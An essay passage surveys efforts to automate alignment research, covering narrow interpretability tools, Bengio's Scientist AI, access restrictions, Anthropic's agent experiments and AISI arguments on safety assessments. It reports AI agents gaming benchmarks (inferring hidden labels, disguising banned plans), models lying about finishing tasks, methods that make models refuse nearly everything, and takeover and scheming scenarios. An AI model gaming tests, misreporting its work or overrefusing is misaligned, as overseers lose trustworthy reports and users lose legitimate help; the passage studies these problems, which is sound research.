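Some research tools can do only one kind of task. In a well-known early attempt to automate part of alignment research, OpenAI researchers in 2023 had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 responded to. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on various pieces of text. The closer the predictions were to the neuron's actual activity, the higher the explanation scored. Leike told Filan that researchers need to examine individual neurons so as not to miss details, but also need to cover the whole model, and that they can only do both with automation.

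Rathi and Radford used a later version of this idea to build their medical filter. They started with an existing tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. One Claude model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another sorted the explanations into medical and non-medical. The researchers discarded features with unreliable explanations, which left 600 medical ones. Because the explanations still varied widely in quality, a token usually counted as medical only if it strongly activated at least two medical features.

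A small classifier trained on the resulting labels marks medical tokens and does nothing else. On web documents it scored 0.894, where 1 is perfect, while a classifier built on a larger general-purpose model scored 0.812. So a narrow tool can do its one job better than a tool built from a more general system.

But the narrow classifier depended on general models, which wrote and sorted the explanations. OpenAI's project relied on GPT-4 in the same way. Rathi and Radford still had to think of the project, notice that the explanations were unreliable and decide what to do about it. A developer could build a hundred such tools and run a very productive laboratory with people choosing the tools, connecting them and interpreting the output. An AI system that took over that work would need the general research skills that the tools were meant to make unnecessary.

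### Building a system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without acting in it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the design as a world model that forms theories to explain observations and an inference engine that answers questions and gives the uncertainty of each answer. A researcher could ask which of three training methods would reduce flattery most, and the system would give a probability for each and take no further action.

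In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues argue that such a system could support scientific research, including research that needs experiments. They also want it to monitor and filter the outputs of other AI systems, and to help design future superintelligent systems with stronger safety assurances. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, announces a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero's design principle is that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from preferences about what happens in the world.

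Alignment research and capabilities research both depend on understanding how training affects a system's behavior. A system that can predict which training method will reduce flattery can probably predict which one will improve coding. Helping to design future superintelligent systems is also hard to classify as purely alignment research. Building an AI only for alignment research might prevent it from taking up capabilities research on its own initiative, which would be valuable, but people could still ask it for help with capabilities research.

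A programmer could easily write a loop that asks a Scientist AI for the most informative next experiment, runs it, adds the result to the next question and repeats. The AI itself would still have no goals, but together with the loop it would do research much as an agent does. Bengio's proposal to use a Scientist AI as a monitor is more relevant to separating alignment research from capabilities research, because the monitor could restrict how another system is used by checking its work and blocking capabilities research.

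### Leaving the skill in place and restricting its use

A company could also accept that its automated researcher has general skills, and restrict how people use it. The company could forbid using it for capabilities work, give only the alignment team access, or train the model to refuse capabilities requests.

Such measures restrict how a skill is used without removing it. Refusal training and output filters leave the underlying capability intact, as Roland and colleagues note, and people can get at it with carefully written prompts or further training. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that relies on the capability remaining, in which a model is trained to give hazardous answers when its reply opens with a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The company's server adds the marker, so whoever runs the server decides who can use the hazardous knowledge. A user who pastes the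 marker into a question gets a refusal.

Roland and colleagues' modules can also control access. A company could train one model and switch the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public. In the team's experiments, this produced five versions of a model with about as much training compute as one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar use for their models' ability to learn from supplied text. A company could give trusted users' copies access to a specialist library and withhold it from everyone else. These arrangements can limit what an outsider's version of the model can do, but the company still has the module and the library.

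How well a restriction works depends on who holds the model. A customer who uses it through a company's website is subject to the model's refusals and the company's monitoring. Someone who downloads the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, can switch off the monitoring and train the refusals away. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, even the best protections added after the main training withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining when outside teams test them.

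The developer has more control over the AI than any outsider and a strong commercial reason to want capabilities research. Access rules usually protect a company against misuse by its customers, but this rule would have to restrain the company itself, and its managers could lift it whenever a competitor pulled ahead. An outside auditor with access to the usage records might make the rule harder to drop quietly. Auditing seems more achievable than proving that a model lacks a skill, but the auditor would need some way to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research.

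### A request that could come from either side

Suppose someone asks an automated researcher to make a reward model's training more stable. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model. The reward model's training is unstable if, for example, two runs on the same data produce reward models that give high scores to different answers.

The flattery team has good reason to want a stable reward model. If one run happens to produce a reward model that scores praise highly, the team can't tell whether its new data made a difference or the run was just unlucky. The coding team might want a stable one so that it can train for longer before the scores become meaningless. The same fix, perhaps smaller adjustments at each training step or an average over five reward models, could work for both teams.

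Filtering can't separate these requests, because a system that can help one team can also help the other. Breaking the job into small tasks would make the requests even harder to tell apart, because it would remove clues about the job's purpose. A tool for stabilising reward models would work on either team's model, and a Scientist AI would give both teams the same prediction about which fix was best.

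A rule on use would have to go by something other than the content of the request. One possibility, from a comment on *Defining alignment research*, is the researcher's aim. The commenter would say that someone who studies neural networks purely out of interest is doing basic science, not alignment or capabilities research. By that standard, the request is alignment research when it comes from the flattery team and capabilities research when the coding team makes it.

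An automated researcher can't tell a team's aim from its request, though, and a coding team that expected a refusal could say it was working on flattery. The company could check who was asking and what they went on to train, then approve the flattery team's request and refuse the coding team's. But if the two teams share their training code, as teams at one company easily might, the coding team will get the fix the next time it updates its copy.

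## Which is being automated first, alignment research or machine-learning research in general?

Even if one system can do both kinds of research, developers could automate alignment research first. They might assign their agents to it first, or alignment problems might be easier for the agents. In two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, AI agents did one kind of alignment research quite well. Most of the evidence on automating ML research in general comes from AI companies measuring their own work.

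### A weak model teaching a strong one

People can only correct a model's mistakes if they notice them. As models become better than people at a task, more of people's feedback will be wrong. Researchers study this on a small scale by using a weak model in place of people. The weak model labels some examples, getting many of them wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model does nearly as well as if it had learnt from the correct answers, instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

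Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe how they gave this problem to a team of AI agents in spring 2026. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between them it recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

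Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learnt from correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent had its own workspace, where it came up with ideas, wrote code, trained models and analysed results. The agents shared their findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

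One of their simpler methods, which any ML engineer would recognise, trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as using interpretability tools or giving some of the data more weight. Agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the two human researchers. People also chose the problem, built the datasets and decided how to score the results, so Clark's claim in *Import AI 454* (2026) that proposing directions was their only meaningful role seems too strong.

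The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. The best one scored 0.94 on a maths task and 0.47 on a coding task. Another scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, and the result improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The method relies on the student model already having clear preferences between replies, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to be useful. The researchers suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too crudely, and they tried only one method, so this failure doesn't rule out better results with a large model.

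The agents also cheated. On the maths task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the program instead. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not expected any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries. Agents could also submit any number of times and keep whichever training runs happened to score well. This problem was milder, but disqualification couldn't fix it, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

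The comparison shows that a company can buy a lot of progress on this problem for $18,000, but not that an agent is better than a person hour for hour, because the two researchers had far less working time than the agents' 800 hours.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the other, broader experiment, which used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Anthropic first published the study in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title makes a weaker claim, and the text now describes the agents' methods as "largely" preserving general capability, rather than simply preserving it.

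Five of the ten failures were sycophancy (the subject of the flattery project), lying under pressure, helping with a harmful request disguised by a trick (a jailbreak), obeying instructions hidden in a document, and revealing private information. The other five were seeking power, making claims that a source did not support, letting someone's demographic group influence what the model wrote, exploiting a stand-in for what the user wanted, and hiding uncertainty.

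Each failure had a target model with two to seven billion parameters, and three to five benchmarks on which the agents tried to raise the model's scores. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score was closed by the new training. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on each of three benchmarks would score 0.5, while one that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would score zero.

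Work on each failure started with reading. Four agents searched the literature and wrote up the methods they found in enough detail for someone to reproduce them. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent:

1. read the survey and the other agents' results
2. chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it, before there were any results to report
3. submitted its code to another copy of Opus 4.8, which checked that it followed the rules
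4. trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a chip suited to AI training
5. sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring and posted the result for the other agents

The rules banned benchmark data and any training examples written by a stronger model, so most methods used the target model's own answers. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work.

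A model trained not to give in to users may also learn to contradict everyone, which was the danger in the flattery project. The best method in the deception project addressed this risk by showing the model pairs of texts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model learnt to correct the false statement and to continue normally from the true one. An agent can evidently anticipate such side effects, at least when its instructions warn that several tests will count and that simple tricks won't raise the score.

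### Did the fixes hold up?

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark that the agents never saw. The agents' highest-scoring method beat the original model on this hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, a tool that uses an AI model to invent situations that might provoke bad behaviour. The new models behaved better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation. The same methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

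These results depended on having several benchmarks. When a team of agents working on hidden instructions had only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a single benchmark, also found methods that barely helped on other benchmarks. Some of their methods scored well by making the model refuse nearly everything. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, and a separate check rejected the method. People had selected the benchmarks for the main experiment and read examples from each, so a good part of the agents' success came from this preparation.

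The effect on the models' other abilities is less clear. Each method had to pass tests of general knowledge, maths and following instructions. Knowledge scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten cases. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The tests were small, so a method usually failed only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests can rule out a collapse in ability but can't show that the model is as capable as before.

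Afterwards, a monitor looked for signs of cheating in the records of all 1,601 methods that the agents had proposed. Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a banned plan (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods that the researchers reported.

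The true rate could be higher, because 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. The same model did the research and confirmed the cases. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score might manipulate the tests.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

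The comparison favored the agents. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, so they could not use results to improve them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, saw every score and built on whatever had helped. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good that method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, which made the agents' task there fairly easy. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to overtake the people.

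For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. Anthropic reports that the human researchers closed 20% of the gap and the agents 85% (the paper's appendix puts the agents at 82%). Because the ideas were so similar, much of the difference probably came from the chance to keep adjusting the details. A person who could run 150 experiments might have found the same adjustments, but at a far higher cost. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, excluding the cost of the training chips.

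The researchers also gave some agents a human idea to start from. Over 30 runs in each group, these agents did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because they all soon drifted towards the same type of method. Clark had said the true question was when machines would be able to propose their own research directions effectively, and for these ten problems it seems they already can. But both groups had read the same survey of earlier research, so even the agents without a human's suggestion were drawing on many human ideas.

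### Aligning a more capable model

Most of this work used a strong model to fix much weaker ones. But the plan to automate alignment research requires each model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On Epoch AI's capability index, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158.

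The early version of Opus 4.8 had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures together, and it could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65% in a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A similar stage of training for Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers.

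The result is striking for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on this same audit. Anthropic's full training presumably has to deal with many problems beyond these ten. Sonnet 5 was the weaker model, but only by two points on the index, which is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

The trial still makes the August study more relevant to real development than the spring study, whose only test on a large Anthropic model found no clear improvement. Chen and colleagues did not test how the fixes hold up after much more training on other tasks, and neither trial shows this.

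### The same loop with a different target

If a developer wanted these agents to make a model better at fixing software bugs, most of the August set-up could stay the same.

| Part of the loop | What changes if coding is the target |
|---|---|
| Literature survey | The search topic |
| Choosing and writing up a method | Nothing |
| Checking the code for rule-breaking | Little, though the developer might now allow examples from a stronger model |
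| Training on one GPU | Nothing, unless coding needs longer runs |
| Benchmarks the agents try to improve | Coding problems replace the alignment tests |
| Hidden benchmark | Unseen coding problems replace it |
| Check for side effects | Alignment tests could join the capability tests |
| Petri audit | Unfamiliar software projects replace the invented scenarios |
| Sharing results | Nothing |

A company that builds such a loop for alignment also gets most of a loop for capabilities research, because the tests change but most of the rest stays the same, as with the flattery and coding projects. Researchers are already studying the general version. PostTrainBench, which Chen and colleagues cite, tests whether AI agents can automate post-training.

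It doesn't follow that the agents would make equally fast progress on coding. Chen and colleagues wanted target models that behaved badly despite being able to behave well, so they left out any model that scored close to zero on a benchmark, since such a low score might mean that the model lacked the ability to do better. A model that can name the capital of Australia but gives in when a user objects can learn to stand firm from its own earlier answers, and half an hour of training might be enough. That might be far too little for a model that has never managed to fix a certain kind of bug, because it has no good answers of its own to learn from.

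That could make some alignment problems easier to automate than capabilities research. But capabilities researchers also try to bring out skills a model already has, and agents might do well at that too. The August study can't settle this because its agents had no capability score to improve.

### How much general ML research do agents do?

Outside alignment, the largest claims of automation come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both concern their own staff and models. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028 would also set its own research questions.

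The intern still needs substantial supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Most of the agents' work was coding, evaluation, fixing problems with research systems and watching over training runs, and only a small part was high-level planning. In the flattery project, agents doing this kind of work would cover much of the 70 hours of ordinary ML work but little of the other 30.

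OpenAI also found that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them in August than ever before, and that the increase went along with greater use of Codex, its coding agent. But the researchers also had much more compute by then, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents. The Rundown AI points out other weaknesses in the figures. One measure counts how long agents run rather than how much useful research they produce. The charts of successful tasks leave out cases with uncertain outcomes, and some of the people OpenAI counts as researchers work in support roles.

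In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic gave a single figure for its AI research and development work. It estimated that in August, Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and they might give too much credit to work done by other versions of themselves, or recognise their own contributions more easily than a person's.

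Both companies' measures cover alignment research as well as capabilities research, since an experiment run by OpenAI's intern or led by Claude could be about alignment. The figures therefore measure progress in automating ML research as a whole.

Outsiders have far less evidence, but they can set a harder test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading ML conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents should not have been able to look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

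Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and authors may be strict when judging someone else's answer to their own question. The comparison with the August study is still useful because both used Opus 4.8. The same model found good fixes for ten alignment failures and produced two ML results that experts would not accept. These results don't show that Opus 4.8 is better at alignment than at general ML research, because the difference in how the tasks were set up could alone explain them. Chen and colleagues told their agents what to improve and returned a score after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs an open question and had people judge the answer at the end.

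### What can be said about the order

For experiments with a clear score, developers are automating both kinds of research at about the same time and with the same models. Agents can already do a large part of the search for training methods that reduce known alignment failures in small models. If OpenAI's account is right, they can also do multi-day tasks in general ML research. There is no sign of a period in which agents do a lot of alignment research while people still do nearly all the capabilities research, and for this sort of work it may already be too late for one.

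Cotton-Barratt, writing in November 2026, also expects automated capabilities research and automated empirical alignment research to arrive together. He expects agents to do several things in the not-too-distant future, including finding training methods that raise scores on an alignment benchmark. Chen and colleagues had already reported this for small models in August.

Nobody can yet say which kind of research is closer to being automated overall. To compare them directly, experimenters could give two teams of identical agents the same model and the same compute, then ask one team to reduce the model's sycophancy and the other to improve its coding. Even then, the same proportional improvement might be much easier on one test than on the other. Having human researchers work on both problems, with the same chance to see their scores and try again, would help experimenters estimate how many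 hours of human work the agents saved on each.

Public evidence may also make alignment research look further ahead than it is. A company can publish a better way to reduce sycophancy and gain some goodwill, but if its agents found a much cheaper way to train a coding model, it would have a strong commercial reason to keep that secret. Anthropic has published two detailed studies of agents doing alignment research, but this doesn't mean its agents do more alignment research than any other kind of work.

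The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The agents in Anthropic's two studies ran on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Before the end of the year, Zvi was already discussing the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #195*. He thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued and developers didn't slow down, though he added that they might not. The warning he had quoted earlier from Anthropic's prospectus was about AI progress in general, so it gives no reason to expect alignment research to be automated first.

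If either kind of research falls behind from here, there is some reason to expect it to be alignment. Anthropic admits that it chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because it was unusually easy to score, and that alignment research often involves fuzzier problems than capabilities research. Chen and colleagues have a similar concern about the ten failures in their study. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took about 30 minutes to train and the tests were ready. Some more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and testing a fix could take many such runs.

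## Are the distinctive parts of alignment research harder to automate?

Developers could still automate capabilities research before alignment research, which would be the unwelcome order. This could happen even though agents can already run experiments of both kinds, because experiments are only part of the research.

A fuzzy task has no clear test of success, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, few people could write down rules for spotting a bus in a photograph, but nearly everyone can tell whether the answer is right. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because people can't reliably judge whether they were done well. One example is deciding what fifty experiments on today's models imply about next year's model.

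According to Leike's January 2026 post, *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was writing almost all the research code and could mostly run standard tests and training jobs by itself. It also read most of the transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. Since Sonnet 3.7, Claude models had even passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Leike still thought that fuzzy tasks, such as judging which research is worth doing, might hold back the whole effort.

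Some researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) think capabilities research has fewer fuzzy tasks than alignment research. If it had just as many, those tasks would hold back its automation too.

### When the decisive test is too dangerous to run

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues on AISI's alignment team, looks at what kind of feedback a researcher can get. The most informative feedback is often the most dangerous. For example, a drug developer can test a compound on cells in a dish, which harms nobody but may not predict its effect in patients. Testing it on patients shows that effect directly but may kill someone.

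Suppose an agent working on capabilities proposes a new mixture of code and ordinary text for training a model. The company can train two small models, one on the old mixture and one on the new, and compare their coding scores. If the new mixture leads to a higher score, the company can try it on a larger model, then let a few customers use that model, then see whether more people pay for it. Each test costs more than the last and comes closer to measuring what the company wants to know. If the idea is bad, the company loses money and perhaps some customers, and goes back to the old mixture.

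Suppose an agent working on alignment proposes a training method to stop a model from taking over the company's computers when it has a real chance of succeeding. Researchers can ask the trained model what it would do, put it in a simulated company with fake passwords, or deliberately make a small model misbehave and see whether the method stops it. These tests are safe, but the model might recognise the simulation, and the small model's misbehaviour might have little in common with the kind that arises by accident. The direct test is to give a very capable model real control and wait. If the method has failed, the company may be unable to take back control. Even if nothing went wrong in the first month, the model might be waiting for a better opportunity.

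Griffin calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify". In capabilities research, by contrast, he thinks the feedback itself does little harm. Researchers can eventually use benchmark scores to answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good, much as a company might judge a document about its culture by later profits. He still doesn't think automating capabilities research is safe, because the improved model could be misaligned.

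Griffin doesn't think that delay explains much of the difference, because answers can take a long time in both fields. Alignment researchers also can't solve the problem by training agents to please human reviewers, because the agents may learn to make their work look like good alignment research without getting better at the research.

Researchers can safely get feedback on much alignment work. The flattery team can release its new model, listen to complaints and withdraw it if necessary. The ten failures in Anthropic's August study were also fairly safe to test, and Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. The argument applies to the remaining work, where a model has to behave well in a situation too dangerous to test.

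How much this matters depends on how well safe tests on one model predict the behaviour of the next. *Alignment is not solved* describes the move towards an automated researcher as a series of small improvements, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go. If behaviour also changes gradually, a model's record in ordinary use is useful evidence about its slightly more capable successor. But if a model starts to behave differently only once it could get away with it, even a long clean record could be very weak evidence.

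Griffin also points out that there is no common unit for comparing the speed of the two fields. Alignment research is fast enough if the methods for aligning a model of a certain capability are ready before someone builds one.

### Using each model to assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at AISI, follow the plan to automate alignment research through several generations of models:

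1. The developer starts with Agent 0 and establishes that it isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on aligning and testing Agent 1.
3. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2.

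The hope is that each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so that aligning it remains feasible. Over time, people hand more of the research to the agents. Each assessment must therefore also estimate whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to use it on the next agent.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with agents that have no hidden aims but still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside the case where an AI deliberately undermines alignment research. That would raise different problems, because people would have to catch errors designed to get past them and the AI could hold back its best research. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent and everyone knows this.

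At first people would do most of the fuzzy work. They would choose research directions, decide whether a result holds outside the laboratory and write the assessment. But the agents' apparently crisp tasks already contain small judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a test environment and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Later, agents would invent the metrics and research programmes and write more of the assessments themselves. People would then oversee the research by reading reports, as a funding body does with its grants.

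People often make fuzzy judgements badly too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up this idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Later work exposed the mistake, which had caused no deaths in the meantime. If a safety assessment is mistaken, the developer might deploy a misaligned agent before later work exposes the error.

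Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be worse than human ones, mainly because of how agents are trained. If developers reward an agent whenever human reviewers approve of its research, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The reviewers' approval is then less reliable for the agent's work than it would be for a human colleague's.

Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one example from the paper, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it, which reveals the purpose of the test. A person would be unlikely to do that. Models can also pick up on subtle signs of who wrote a text, so a similar leak could happen without a revealing file name. Some arguments that a superintelligent system is safe may use ideas that no person can follow, so reviewers couldn't check them.

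The amount of research makes this worse, because reviewers with a thousand papers to read may rush. Bad metrics are particularly harmful. The flattery team lost three projects to a bad metric, and a whole field of agents might spend months improving a score that another agent had defined badly.

The paper supports its claim about errors with figures on models from spring 2026, which newer models have since replaced. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models can misreport their work without any long-term plan to do harm. They are weaker evidence for errors that nobody detects, since Anthropic and OpenAI detected these, and the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their prediction is about harder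 work, and it is difficult to collect examples of mistakes that everyone has missed.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Treated as independent evidence, they make scheming look very unlikely. But perhaps all ten depend on the same theory of how models work, such as the theory that post-training picks out one of the many characters a model learnt to imitate from text. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong too.

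Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that before any research, the chance that the new agent is scheming is 50%. Each paper reports one test. An honest agent always passes, and a scheming agent passes half the time. However, there is a chance q that the shared theory is wrong, and in that case a scheming agent passes every test as well. After the agent has passed n tests:

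r = (1 − q) / 2ⁿ + q

chance of scheming = r / (1 + r)

| Papers (n) | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent (q = 0) | Chance of scheming if the shared theory has a 10% chance of being wrong (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

Someone who treats the ten papers as independent will estimate the risk at about 0.1%, when it is actually about 9.2%. Ten more papers of the same kind would barely change that, whereas a single further test that didn't depend on the theory would lower the risk from 9.2% to about 4.8%.

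In practice nobody would know q, or even that the papers shared an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways that papers could come to share one. Copies of one agent have the same weights and training data, reviewers tend to have the same blind spots, and researchers borrow one another's methods. The link between two papers that use the same interpretability tool is easy to see, but links are harder to see when a whole group of papers depends on something that no two of them appear to share. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 becomes able to interfere with its own training, all the papers that assumed this was impossible fail at once.

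A developer could make the combining easier by asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most. But the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice, which is another fuzzy task.

Human researchers also copy one another's assumptions, so it is fairer to compare AI agents with the present field than with perfectly independent experts. But the present field does include people with different training who want to prove each other wrong. A developer could get some of that variety by using agents from rival companies, although those agents would have learnt from much of the same text.

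### What could be done about the errors

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must be good at hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks before anyone relies on them, and that training on human approval alone can't make them good enough. They see two main ways forward.

One approach is to train agents on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. Suppose a developer wants an agent that can design an experiment to show whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade such designs, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because predictions are easy to grade. The agent may learn a lot about why models behave as they do, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it will have learnt to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether the skill has carried over, the developer needs either a good theory of how training generalises or some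 other way to grade the original task.

The other approach is scalable oversight, usually by splitting a hard question into easier ones. One question in a safety assessment might be how much evidence an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model provides about Agent N+1. Experts could still disagree about that, but splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Combining the answers is harder. In debate, two AI systems argue until a judge has to settle only one disputed step, and the method relies on the conclusion following from the steps. But in a safety assessment each answer is a probability, and the ten papers show what goes wrong when people combine probabilities as if they were independent. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method deals with this satisfactorily.

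Most of the proposed experiments use fuzzy tasks with known answers. Researchers can find such tasks by giving a non-expert work that an expert can grade, or by using research completed after a model's training cutoff. They could also give agents the notes and code from the halfway point of a completed project, then compare the agents' progress with the original team's. Asking agents to forecast groups of related events would directly test whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent. To study the reviewing problem, one team could tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with its own agents, could try to find them.

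A less obvious proposal is to have an agent read a large body of research and then produce a few new studies that capture its findings. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have far less evidence to check and fewer papers to combine. This wouldn't help if the original research was wrong, since a good summary would be wrong too.

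Safety engineers in other industries already diagram how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and researchers could do the same with the evidence about a model. None of these proposals needs a superintelligent system, so researchers can start on them now. The proposals would also let researchers measure how many hidden errors there are and how often one would change the verdict. So far, the argument gives good reasons to expect such errors but no estimate of either number.

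### Is judging research easier than doing it?

The plan has always relied on people being able to recognise good alignment research. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that judging work isn't always easier than producing it. For example, it is much easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine. But he claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to judge than to produce.

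For a lot of research, checking the work seems easier than producing it. In an afternoon, a reader can find a hole in a proof that took a year to write. This also fits Leike's original idea of asking a model for a hundred suggestions. If one of them is an excellent test for flattery and the team can recognise it, the other 99 do no harm.

A safety assessment is hard to check because it mostly claims that something is absent. One reader of Carlsmith's essay imagined an AI that reviews a paper for missing ideas. If the AI names one, a researcher can usually check whether it matters, but if it says the paper looks good, the researcher has no easy way to check that nothing is missing. Existing models had sometimes failed to mention a serious confusion in work the reader showed them.

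A reviewer checking whether an assessment has missed a dangerous possibility has to think of possibilities that the agent didn't, which is very close to doing the research again. The cases where a mistake would do the most harm are therefore also those where judging research is not much easier than producing it.

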